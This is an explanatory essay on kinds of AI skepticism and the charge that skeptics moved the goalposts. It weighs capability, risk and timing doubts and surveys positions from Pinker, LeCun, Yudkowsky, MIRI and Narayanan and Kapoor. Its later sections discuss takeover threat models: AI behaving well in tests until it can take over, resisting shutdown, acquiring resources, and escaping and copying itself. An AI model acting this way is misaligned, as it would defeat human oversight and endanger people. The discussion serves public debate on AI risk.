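# Doubts about what AI can do, doubts about whether it is dangerous, and the charge that AI skeptics moved the goalposts

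## Two kinds of doubt about AI, and what moving the goalposts means

AI skepticism is a loose name for several doubts about artificial intelligence. Some skeptics doubt that AI systems can do what their makers promise. Others doubt that AI would be dangerous even if it could. Doubts about ability have fared badly in the 2020s, as language models (programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of writing) passed many tests that skeptics had expected them to fail. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, called it the most famous problem in mathematics. Skeptics who are still unworried are now accused of moving the goalposts, a charge that is fair to only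 some of them.

In 2022 the psychologist Steven Pinker was asked whether larger language models would stop making the blunders that two critics, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, kept finding in them. The question itself included the words "moving the goalposts". "Perhaps, though I doubt it," Pinker replied, arguing that enormous amounts of training text could at best make up for the models' lack of any picture of the world. He was wrong about the blunders. Casey Newton's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, in Platformer, reports that by 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 got all of Marcus's old prompts right. Pinker still doubted that AI was dangerous. In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* quoted his view that the case for AI as a threat to humanity throws in "one dubious assumption after another".

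Told in that order, Pinker's response looks like an evasion, but he also wrote in the 2022 letter that even if bigger models did avoid the blunders, this would not show that they were approaching general intelligence. He admitted there that the models had already refuted his intuitions about what such networks could do. His argument against an existential threat did not depend on blunders. Intelligence, he wrote, is the use of information to attain a goal in an environment, so there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and no all-purpose kind that could grow omnipotent. That may be a bad argument, but GPT-4's correct answers to Marcus's prompts do not bear on it, so Pinker did not have to give up his conclusion when his prediction failed.

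### Capability, risk and timing

Capability skepticism is doubt that AI can do a given task, or that it will be able to by a given date. Risk skepticism is doubt that AI would cause a catastrophe even if it were highly capable. The catastrophe at issue is usually an existential one, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. A line of arithmetic shows how the two doubts fit together:

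P(catastrophe) ≈ P(highly capable AI) × P(catastrophe, given highly capable AI)

The last factor is the conditional risk. Capability skeptics think highly capable AI is unlikely, while risk skeptics think the conditional risk is low. Either doubt alone makes the product small, which is why the two groups sound so alike.

Take some invented numbers. Ann puts 10 percent on highly capable AI by 2040 and 50 percent on catastrophe if it comes. Bob puts 90 percent on the same AI and 5 percent on catastrophe. Ann's total is 5 percent and Bob's is 4.5, and in a debate they would sit on the same side of the table. Then some striking result convinces both that highly capable AI by 2040 is certain. Ann's total goes to 50 percent. Bob's goes to 5. If Bob seems unmoved, that is because his calm never came from doubting the technology. (A result could also teach him something about how capable systems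 behave, and then his conditional risk ought to move too.)

Such events are capability thresholds, meaning tasks or test results that mark a level of AI ability, like a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Timing doubt is the view that the danger is not worth attention yet because capable AI is far off. Its conclusion is about risk, but its premise is entirely about capability. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, published in November 2025, Cal Newport compared worrying about superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to planning fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. He would start worrying about paddocks once someone convinced him that "we're actually close to cloning dinosaurs". The comparison does not imply that a Tyrannosaurus would be safe.

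A commenter under Newport's post, who described himself as a superintelligence safety researcher skeptical of large language models, pressed him on how far off he thought superintelligence was. Newport might mean that it is impossible, that it is more than twenty years away, or that it might or might not come within twenty years. The commenter thought the first two positions were overconfident and the third was no excuse for silence, since people routinely plan twenty years ahead for pensions and infrastructure. He himself doubted language models but expected superintelligence to come by some other method, which illustrates that doubt about AI's capabilities is always doubt about a particular kind of AI.

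### Four combinations of the two doubts

Newport comes closest to holding both doubts. He writes in his post that "we have no idea" how to make current systems powerful enough to build cutting-edge computer systems on their own. The evidence that he also doubts the danger is second-hand. *In Defense of Superintelligence*, by Dotterrer, a regular listener to Newport's podcast, reports that in the episode accompanying the post Newport disputed both the claim that the risk is existential and the claim that superintelligence is possible and inevitable. On danger, the post itself offers only the dinosaur comparison, which is a doubt about timing, so it leaves open what Newport would think of the risk if he came to believe in the technology.

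Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, doubts AI's capabilities and also fears the harm it could do. In December 2024 he told Newton that AI would definitely improve but that generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT, "may or may not". That same week he was calling for a dedicated AI regulator, and he had written that nobody can guarantee a given system will be honest or harmless. The artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, holds a purer form of this view. He finds the evidence for human-level AI flimsy and thinks the greatest risk is people's misplaced faith in "extremely brittle systems". Because he sees AI's weakness as the source of the danger, a more capable and reliable system might worry him less. Neither man predicts extinction, and Marcus has played down that risk, so on the strict definition he is a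 risk skeptic, though he worries a great deal about smaller harms.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, holds the opposite pair of views, expecting AI to become highly capable without causing a catastrophe. In March 2024, when LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist, Lex Fridman introduced him on his podcast as believing that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, will come one day, will be good, and will not escape human control. HackerNoon reposted that introduction. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun called the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else".

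LeCun is a mixed case. Leiter Reports' *AI is “dumber than a cat”* (2024) quotes an interview from that October in which he ranked current models well below household pets and dismissed the fear that AIs will soon be powerful enough to be hazardous as "complete B.S." He was unworried about the near term because the models were weak, and about the long term because he expected humans to control them. Progress in AI can undermine the first reason without affecting the second.

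Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned about superintelligence since the early 2000s. He expects AI to reach it and the result to be catastrophic. In a November 2026 statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, he wrote that the methods behind the Riemann proof should carry over to anything a computer can definitely test, including "make AI better at making AI". He compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent, which is below weapons grade but comes from a process line that might reach it unpredictably soon.

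Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a claim about the risk if superintelligence is built. The title is a conditional, and so is the thesis, which *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* quotes as beginning "If any company or group". Newport's chief complaint about Yudkowsky was that he never explains how anyone will succeed in building superintelligence. That complaint is about whether it will be built, so both men could be right.

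### What the label "AI skeptic" hides

Newton's Platformer essay of December 2024, the best-known attempt to sort the critics, divides them into two camps. External critics, who post about AI on social networks and in newsletters, hold that it "is fake and sucks". Internal critics, who build or study AI, hold that it is "real and dangerous". By Newton's account, the external critics reason that language models only predict text and do not understand concepts, that making them bigger brings diminishing returns, that these limits are permanent, and that the investors will never get their money back. The rarely stated conclusion is that superintelligence is unlikely to arrive any time soon, if ever, which is why Newton put "phony comforts" in his title.

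Those are all doubts about capability, and the comfort people draw from them is a doubt about timing. Newton has a point against people who reason that way, but his scheme includes only calm doubters and frightened believers. It has no place for LeCun, and it misplaces Marcus. Newton treats Marcus as the academic authority behind "fake and sucks" but agrees with him about the regulator. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus protested that Newton had left out his Senate testimony and his books, including *Taming Silicon Valley*. Near the end of his own essay, Newton granted that both camps think AI could go "really, really badly", which is hard to reconcile with his claim that skeptics enjoy a phony comfort.

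Benjamin Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, answered within a week. Riley writes about AI in education and counts himself a skeptic. Simon Willison (2024), a programmer whom Riley listed, summed up the reply as proposing "at least nine different groups". Eight are wings of a movement:

- cognitive scientists
- neuroscientists and linguists
- critics of AI art and literature
- critics of AI in schools
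- scholars of technology and oppression around Timnit Gebru's institute DAIR
- "neo-Luddite" commentators
- skeptics of AI doom, whom he calls the Princeton school
- technical explainers

The ninth is Marcus, who would not fit in any one wing. Riley asked whether the members of each wing think AI is fake or sucks. The answer was no for seven wings and "Kind of" for the neo-Luddites. When Riley pressed Newton to name skeptics other than Marcus, Newton named only the journalist Ed Zitron and the site Pivot to AI, both from the neo-Luddite wing.

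Riley was right that Newton had mistaken part of AI skepticism for the whole. But Riley groups skeptics by profession and grievance, not by whether they doubt AI's capability or its danger. His cognitive scientists doubt that more data and computing power will turn language models into AGI, yet many of them expect it by other routes. The critics in education worry because the tools work, since a fake, Riley remarks, would not tempt students to skip the thinking. Skepticism about risk seems most obviously to belong to the Princeton school, named for the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Yet in Riley's summary, even that school's position rests on a claim about capability, that AI is "not so powerful that it's going to kill us all". Whether AI progress should have alarmed a given skeptic therefore depends on why that person was calm, which can't be determined from their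 group alone.

Academic surveys of risk skepticism are written by people who worry about AI risk. Roman Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, collected several dozen objections under six headings: priorities, technical issues, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. The technical heading includes both a doubt about capability, "Superintelligence is Impossible", and a doubt about risk, "Superintelligence Would (Probably) Not Be Catastrophic". The doubt about timing, "Too Far", is listed under priorities. Yampolskiy accepted that doubt about future superintelligence should be called skepticism rather than denial, because the evidence for that risk is weaker. He still compared AI risk skepticism to climate denial, listed ignorance and conflict of interest among its causes, and ended with ways to reduce it.

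*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a longer survey, went further and sorted the doubts "by the type of mistaken thinking involved". It calls doubt about timing the "Crux of Time Illusion", where a crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on a larger one. It likens waiting for warning signs to buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already burning. On that view, setting any condition for worrying is a mistake. The surveys are useful as catalogues, but they cannot show whether a skeptic dealt honestly with new evidence, because they count the skeptic as mistaken before any evidence comes in.

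### Four tests for moved goalposts

A condition for concern is an event that someone said in advance would make them more worried. Moving the goalposts is keeping a conclusion after one's own stated condition for changing it is met, without giving a reason. The charge therefore has four parts, and it fails if any one of them is missing:

1. The person stated a condition beforehand.
2. Events met it.
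3. The person's conclusion stayed the same.
4. The person gave no reason for keeping it.

The charge of moving the goalposts does not apply to Pinker. He never said he would worry if AI stopped making a particular blunder, and he said beforehand that even if AI stopped making such blunders, that would not show AGI was near.

The fourth test is only whether there was a reason. Whether the reason is good is a separate and usually more interesting question. In 2020 Marcus published simple problems that GPT-2 failed. When told that two trophies were on a table and another was added, for example, the model gave the total as five. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, described in 2022 what tended to follow such lists: a bigger model solves the problems, and the objectors find slightly harder ones and declare that these are the ones requiring true intelligence. Benjamin Todd made a similar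 complaint in February 2025, in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*. Marcus had found a chatbot making mistakes in a table of American states; Todd gave the task to OpenAI's o1, which got all fifty. Marcus's reply to this kind of evidence, which he gave to Newton, was that models often learn the exact examples that critics publish and still miss slight variations. That claim can be checked, because anybody can write new variations and count the errors.

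All of this concerns capability tests, which are tasks proposed to show whether AI can reason, understand or create. Moving a capability test protects the conclusion that AI lacks some ability, which is different from moving a condition for concern to protect the conclusion that there is no need to worry. A person can move capability tests for years without ever moving a condition for concern, and most of the familiar complaints are about capability tests. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, observed in June 2024 that skeptics keep announcing what deep learning will not be able to do and are "quickly proven wrong", as Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) reports. His criticism of capability forecasts has held up very well, but it doesn't apply to people who were unworried for reasons other than those forecasts.

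Two clear examples appeared in the days after the Riemann proof. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Duede argued that the AI's work falls short of a proof because a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. They moved a capability test and openly gave their reason. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) writes that less than a week after the news, a fellow researcher told him that AI lacks genuine creativity because no AI has ever come up with a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis.

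Häggström calls this goalpost-moving, and he has a strong objection to the new standard. An open problem takes years to acquire that kind of prestige, and the best models have done independent research-level mathematics for less than a year, so AI could hardly have met the standard yet, however capable it is. But by Häggström's account, the colleague was talking about creativity. Häggström doesn't report the colleague setting any earlier condition or saying anything about danger.

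Yudkowsky's statement on the proof does concern danger. He wrote that the Riemann hypothesis was the mathematical result people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. If he is right, those people can be held to the condition they set, but he does not say who they were. Under the first test, a skeptic who never named the Riemann hypothesis can't be held to that condition.

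Newport did say that he will worry once someone has convinced him that superintelligence is close. Because his calm depends on timing, progress in capability is directly relevant to it. But only Newport can tell whether he has been convinced, whereas an outsider can check something like whether an AI has proved a theorem. This makes the second test very hard to apply to him.

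## The view that passing capability thresholds obliged skeptics to worry more

Newport's Tyrannosaurus is a vivid example of doubt about timing, the kind of doubt people usually have in mind when they accuse skeptics of moving the goalposts. These critics can make their case without finding a skeptic who once said that an AI solving the Riemann hypothesis would be a reason for alarm. They can argue that calling AI "too far off" to worry about implies that people should worry once it is near. They can argue that capability makes AI dangerous, so a more capable AI is a more dangerous one. Or they can point out that skeptics used their doubts to tell other people what to work on, and ask what has replaced those doubts.

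### What "too far off" commits a skeptic to

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, described the older dispute in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025). Before ChatGPT, some people thought very advanced AI might arrive within ten or twenty years. They wanted to start at once on safety research, international agreements and security at AI companies, since such preparations could take decades. Their opponents saw no evidence that AI would get very advanced in the next thirty years or so, and preferred to work on bias, surveillance and poor labor conditions. Toner thinks this was a sensible disagreement. She also recalls that the early date once needed a long defense, such as a 2016 post of 8,500 words arguing that the chance of very advanced AI by 2036 was more than 10 percent.

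"AI is far off, so there is no need to worry" does not strictly entail that people should worry once AI is near, since someone can believe that the danger is both distant and imaginary. But a person who gives distance as the only reason not to worry implies that the danger would matter if it were close, because distance would otherwise be irrelevant. When the distance shrinks, that person should give the subject some attention. This applies to Newport. It applies only partly to LeCun, whose long-term calm rested on human control, and hardly at all to Pinker.

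The computer scientist Stuart Russell would say that this is too lenient on the skeptics. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), he argued that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the trouble will come. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. He used this example against Andrew Ng's quip about overpopulation on Mars, and MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* made a similar reply to Oren Etzioni. If Russell is right, the skeptics who waited were wrong even before AI passed any tests. But the analogy makes his case look easier than it is, because everyone agrees that an asteroid impact would be a disaster, while people who agree on when advanced AI will arrive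 still dispute whether it would be one.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that even skeptics who sincerely mean to start worrying when the time comes will get no clear signal that it has come. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had students fill out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Of eight groups of three, five did nothing about it. Students responded 75 percent of the time when alone, but only 10 percent of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. Yudkowsky thought the students held back more from fear of looking foolish than from doubt about the smoke. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but when it sounds, everyone knows at once that they can leave without embarrassment.

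Yudkowsky expected AI to give many warning signs but no clear alarm. Part of his evidence came from a conference panel of well-known AI researchers, who had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, two panelists answered, more tentatively than before. One named a robot putting away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then getting 50 or 60 percent of them right, and the panelist was confident that they would not reach 80 or 90 percent within two years. A few months later, a new result reached up to 70 percent, closer to the predicted limit but still below it.

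Yudkowsky concluded that the panel's confidence about the coming decades wasn't based on a model of progress. The panelists may instead have stayed silent out of ordinary caution in front of an audience, and he credited most of them with knowing how hard their field is to forecast. His question is still fair, because someone who can rule out AGI for thirty years should be able to name something much smaller that won't happen in the next two.

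His historical examples are more one-sided. In 1901, two years before they flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. A MetaFilter reader objected that AI had the opposite history, because people had been calling it ten years away since before the reader was born. Yudkowsky did acknowledge that people also say "fifty years" when the thing really is fifty years away. But he argued that not seeing how to do something feels the same either way, so the feeling can't be used to predict when it will happen.

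The essay also contains a good defense of people who move capability tests. Nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task takes, Yudkowsky argued, so the impressive tasks that machines manage first tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had overrated. He thought AI enthusiasts overlooked this effect when they complained that people stop calling something AI once a machine can do it. Yudkowsky wrote that the main lesson of Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov was that a machine can play chess without methods that carry over to other things. He gave more weight to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, because it looked like fairly general techniques applied to one game. A skeptic who studies how a system passed a test and then discounts the result is doing what Yudkowsky did with Deep Blue.

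The reception of the Riemann proof fits his forecast about smoke. On the day of the announcement, *The Riemann Hypothesis Has (Likely) Fallen?* (Bauschard 2026) raised the possibility that AI was nearing recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems build better AI systems. De Toffoli and Duede called the same proof an empty triumph. The explainer *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists earlier candidates for an alarm, including chess, Go, the Turing test and making art, that AI achieved without most people concluding that AGI was imminent.

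Many people became alarmed without agreeing on a warning sign. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited living scientists in AI, signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. This does not refute Yudkowsky, who predicted that people would disagree about the signs, not that few would worry.

Yudkowsky's essay weakens the charge that skeptics moved the goalposts in bad faith, because if every milestone is arguable, arguing about one doesn't prove it. But the essay strengthens another form of the charge, because "I will worry when there is a clear sign" then amounts in practice to a policy of never worrying. Yudkowsky wanted anyone who says "later" to produce a schedule of what to do and when. He advised those who really meant to work on AI safety later to spend a couple of hours every six months on the best plan they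 could devise, and to publish it even if it was bad. Newport promises to worry once somebody convinces him, but he gives no such schedule.

### Capability as the source of the danger

Doubters like LeCun and Pinker, who had reasons besides timing, are out of reach of everything so far. To reach them, the accuser has to show that capability itself brings the danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work, set out that case in MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), written mainly by Rob Bensinger. It has four steps:

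1. AI progress will not stop at human ability.
2. A superintelligence will very likely pursue goals.
3. They will very likely be the wrong goals.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal to humanity.

The argument against a ceiling is mostly about hardware and history. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and engineers can sometimes get ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, while the human birth canal limited how large a brain evolution could produce. In Go, AI went from never beating a professional to never losing to one within a year. An earlier wording of the essay claimed that AI vastly outperforms humans as soon as it can do a task at all, or very soon afterwards. When MIRI posted the essay to the forum LessWrong in 2025, a commenter objected that this was false of chess, essay writing, programming and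 much else, and the current text is milder. He thought the point mattered because a few years of roughly human-level AI would give people time and help to prepare, and that three such years would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

*The Problem* calls an AI goal-directed if it keeps changing the world in ways that bring about a particular long-term result, whether or not it has feelings or desires. The chess program Stockfish does this on a chessboard. The essay argues that finishing any long and complicated project in a world full of surprises takes the same persistence, so an AI that is good at long projects will be goal-directed more or less by definition.

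MIRI's case that a very intelligent machine would not necessarily work out the right goals leans on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Russell illustrates the thesis with a self-driving car, which will not start refusing addresses divisible by 17 just because it becomes a better driver. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society for a goal that humans had set would also understand the trouble it was causing them. Russell replied that the program might understand the trouble perfectly well but would have no reason to avoid it if its goal left out the things people were losing.

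That answers Brooks, but the thesis is only about which combinations are possible. MIRI argues that the wrong goals are likely because of how companies make AI. Developers adjust a huge network until its behavior scores well, rather than writing goals into it, and many different inner goals could produce the same good behavior. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced creatures that love sugar and fat, a taste that served them well until they invented junk food. Testing may not reveal bad goals, because an AI that had them and was intelligent enough would behave well until it had a real chance to take over.

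The last step rests on a related idea, that power is useful for almost any goal. An AI is more likely to reach its goal if it stays switched on, keeps that goal and controls more resources. LeCun had often said that AIs would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. Russell answered that no instinct is necessary, since it is "hard to achieve objectives if you're dead". MIRI adds that a superintelligence would win any conflict through better technology, as a modern army would beat one from the 11th century. MIRI also argues that it would not keep humans as trading partners, just as people did not go on trading with their horses once they had cars.

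MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at more than 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Because the probabilities of the steps multiply, each step must be more than 90 percent likely, given the ones before it. AI's successes support some steps more than others. The Riemann proof is good evidence against a ceiling. Progress on long projects supports the claim about goal-directedness, if one accepts that such projects require it. Neither shows that training gives AI the wrong goals, or that an AI with the wrong goals would defeat everyone. A skeptic could grant the first two steps completely, give each of the other two a 10 percent chance, and arrive at a 1 percent chance of extinction.

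Risk skeptics reject those last two steps. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Problem*, a commenter who studies the inner workings of language models wrote that shutting one down is very easy in practice, because there is a button and the model stops. MIRI would answer that a weak system's obedience is little evidence of how a strong one would behave. One defender of the essay compared AI to a dragon that a city raises from a hatchling. However much the keepers learn from the hatchling, they have to be right the first time about the adult, which can burn the city down. A critic replied that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. New circumstances alone do not make failure likely, and anyone who predicts failure has to say which difference would cause it. That seems logically right to me, and it leaves MIRI with more to prove than the dragon comparison suggests.

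Another commenter's objection, and the replies to it, concerned questions that passing a mathematics test does not settle. He doubted that a single AI would ever be in a position to win. People live under markets and bureaucracies, he argued, and a world of many competing AIs would keep even badly motivated ones useful, just as self-interest leads a butcher to provide people's dinner. Others answered that the competitors might be copies of a few models with the same goals, or that superintelligent firms could take everything from humans lawfully, through means such as lobbying and small print.

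The philosopher Richard Chappell makes a much less demanding argument in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026). He argues that urgent research and precautions are warranted if there is even a 1 percent chance that, within a decade, we will develop a technology we cannot be confident humanity would survive. AI's recent progress has made that 1 percent very hard to dispute, so a capability skeptic who rejected the argument on that ground should now accept it or find another objection. The argument is less relevant to whether the striking result should change the mind of someone like Bob, the imaginary risk skeptic who puts the conditional risk at 5 percent. Bob is not confident of survival, so the argument applies to him, but it applied just as well before the result, because he already expected highly capable AI.

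Some harms do follow almost directly from capability. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that if AI does every job better than a human, it will also do any new jobs it creates, leaving none for people. The argument doesn't depend on the AI's goals, which theahura sets aside. A skeptic who dismissed mass unemployment because AI couldn't do the work therefore has good reason to worry more as AI learns to do it. The AI's goals are, however, the central question for extinction risk.

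### The explanation a skeptic owes

People also used doubts about capability to set priorities, as when the opponents in Toner's account put present harms first. Yudkowsky complained in 2017 of authorities who derailed conversations about existential risk by saying that the real problem was the security of self-driving cars. Anyone who gave governments or donors such advice because AI was weak or distant can no longer rely on that reason. Unlike private doubters, advisers whose advice is still in circulation ought to say what it now rests on.

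Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, makes a version of this demand. He thinks long timelines may have been the cautious assumption five or ten years ago, but that they now require AI companies' revenue growth to slow dramatically, and that anyone who expects such a slowdown has the burden of proof. A commenter, Yarrow Bouchard, replied that revenue would also grow fast in an investment bubble, or if AI tools were useful but never led to AGI. Both were arguing about capability. Schubert's burden of proof applies to people who still say AI is far off, so a risk skeptic who agrees with him about timelines has already met it.

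Ben West, another commenter, gave skeptics credit because they had mostly changed their minds "or at least claimed that they never actually believed in long timelines". West thought the second response was less noble but had an equally good result. The result is worse if the claim is false, because a skeptic who denies an old prediction avoids explaining the advice that depended on it. Readers can usually check the claim against old articles and talks.

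In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews (2026), a former skeptic, reexamined the doubts about AI risk within effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good. He pointed to forecasters from those circles, such as Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, whose predictions for AI in 2025 had been very accurate. He also cited Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast of $520 billion in AI infrastructure investment for 2026, which actual investment was on course to exceed. This record is a good reason to take the same people more seriously on other subjects. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because forecasting investment and forecasting how a superintelligence would behave are different skills.

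Skeptics can explain why a passed threshold did not make them worry more. Philip Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* presents AI doom as a story imposed by the AI industry itself. This is a limited reason, because an industry can have selfish motives for spreading a justified fear. Pinker and LeCun have reasons that bear more directly on the danger. Pinker's is that people project a domineering male psychology onto machines, and LeCun's is his point about self-preservation. Russell was already trying to refute both in 2019, so whatever their merit, neither man invented them to get around the milestones of 2026.

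## The view that capability thresholds were never conditions for alarm

Some skeptics never believed that AI's weakness was all that kept people safe. When AI passes a capability threshold, they think one obstacle to disaster is gone but others remain, so they deny that the threshold was ever a reason for alarm.

They are right that a capability can be necessary for harm without being sufficient for it. A car can't run anybody over without fuel, but having fuel doesn't guarantee that it will. Similarly, an AI that cannot program cannot write a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, and so cannot use one to shut down a hospital's network. Even an AI that programs brilliantly would need someone to ask for the worm, or a goal of its own that the worm would serve, and the worm would still have to get past the hospital's defenses.

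Someone who says "AI cannot do X, so there is no need to worry" is not committed to worrying if AI does X. Similarly, filling a car's empty tank makes an accident more likely, but how likely depends on the driver and the brakes. When AI does X, the skeptic loses one reason for calm. Whether they have another depends on what they had already argued, so the dates of their arguments matter.

### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

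Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, gave his reason seven years before the exchange about language models' blunders. He was answering the website Edge's annual question, which that year was about machines that think. He argued that intelligence finds the means to a goal but does not supply the goal: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." In his view, despots and serial killers owe their ambitions to natural selection in one species of primate, and solving problems does not require such ambitions. Pinker accepted that a machine could in principle exceed the human mind, though he doubted that anyone would ever have enough economic reason to build one. His argument about goals is therefore meant to hold however capable AI becomes.

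Pinker's opponents share his premise that intelligence doesn't determine goals, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. Pinker concludes that a brilliant machine need not want to rule, while people who fear AI conclude that it need not want anything good for humans. Both conclusions follow from the premise. The two sides still disagree about what happens when a machine pursues an ordinary goal extremely well.

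Pinker did consider the case of an AI so good at one of its programmed goals, such as commandeering energy, that it trampled on another, such as human safety. He argued that this could happen only if AI arrived faster than engineers could design safeguards, but that progress was "hype-defyingly slow". Human-level AI, he thought, was 15 to 25 years away, as it always had been. He expected engineers to have time to learn from each small step, and to need only the common sense they already use to design table saws and food processors.

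So Pinker had one reason that no test result could refute, but he relied on a doubt about timing to answer the strongest argument against him. His position therefore depends more on AI's progress than his 2022 letter would suggest. He never promised to worry if progress sped up, but it has, and to keep his answer about safeguards he would now have to show that they have improved as quickly.

*Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article by LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador for Scientific American's blog network, made a similar argument without relying on slow progress. They compared intelligence to horns, which help an animal win fights but do not give it the urge to dominate. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. LeCun and Zador argued that AI systems never needed a survival instinct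 because they have not been through natural selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

LeCun and Zador listed dangers they did take seriously, including weapons, rising inequality and the loss of jobs. In their worst case, armies of superintelligent robots fight World War III, but under human command. Because that scenario already assumes superintelligence, no demonstration of AI's abilities could refute their argument.

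Evidence about AI's behavior could count against LeCun and Zador. An AI that resisted being switched off, or took resources that nobody had told it to take, would be such evidence even if it were not very intelligent. Russell's answer, that staying switched on is useful for almost any goal, explains how an AI might do these things without an instinct to. LeCun and Zador were right that AI has no primate ancestors, but they did not consider whether training, which is itself a kind of selection, as in MIRI's comparison with evolution, could have some of the same effects. If training rewards systems for finishing long tasks, it could also favor whatever habits keep a system running.

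### AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most detailed case of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published on April 15, 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything, but over decades and with people in charge. They offer this as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat AI. Their lack of alarm does not depend on AI progress stopping, since they expect AI to become far more advanced than it was when they wrote.

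They argue for measuring power, the ability to change one's environment, instead of intelligence. Humans owe their power largely to tools, so in their view the fair comparison is between an AI and a team of people who also have AI. They see no useful sense in which the AI is more intelligent than that team.

That comparison is reassuring only while the people on the team contribute something. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra pressed Narayanan on this in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, their conversation in the magazine Asterisk, published the same month. She described companies whose human chief executives are nominally in charge but have to let AI make every decision because their competitors do. Narayanan agreed that "we're definitely headed for that world" but wasn't sure that it was a safety risk. He compared it to companies' dependence on the internet and expected it to come gradually,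 over decades. But people still make the decisions at a company that depends on the internet, so the comparison leaves out what worried Cotra.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI's effects will come slowly. Someone has to turn a new method into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organizations and laws have to change around it. Each stage limits how quickly those effects can arrive. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but they thought this was little evidence of whether it could practice law, since exams reward recall, which language models are good at. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a restatement published that September, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) pointed to American air traffic control, which still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century. They also reported that almost a year after ChatGPT got its "thinking"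 models, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day.

Slow adoption explains why jobs might not vanish quickly, but not why AI would be safe. In the restatement, Narayanan and Kapoor said their arguments about economics and safety overlap little, so a reader could accept one set without the other. On safety, they mainly argue that people can control AI without solving alignment, the problem of training AI to act on human values and intentions. They think such control requires no scientific breakthroughs and isn't even especially hard.

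Control in their sense includes ordinary security practice, such as giving a system only the access its task requires. They reject having a person approve every action, because that person either becomes a rubber stamp or loses out to competitors who take less care. Narayanan also told Cotra that everyone should assume that any model can escape and copy itself, because safety "shouldn't rely on that being difficult". He would prefer that society encounter weak escaped models early, so that it can build up something like an immune system before strong ones arrive.

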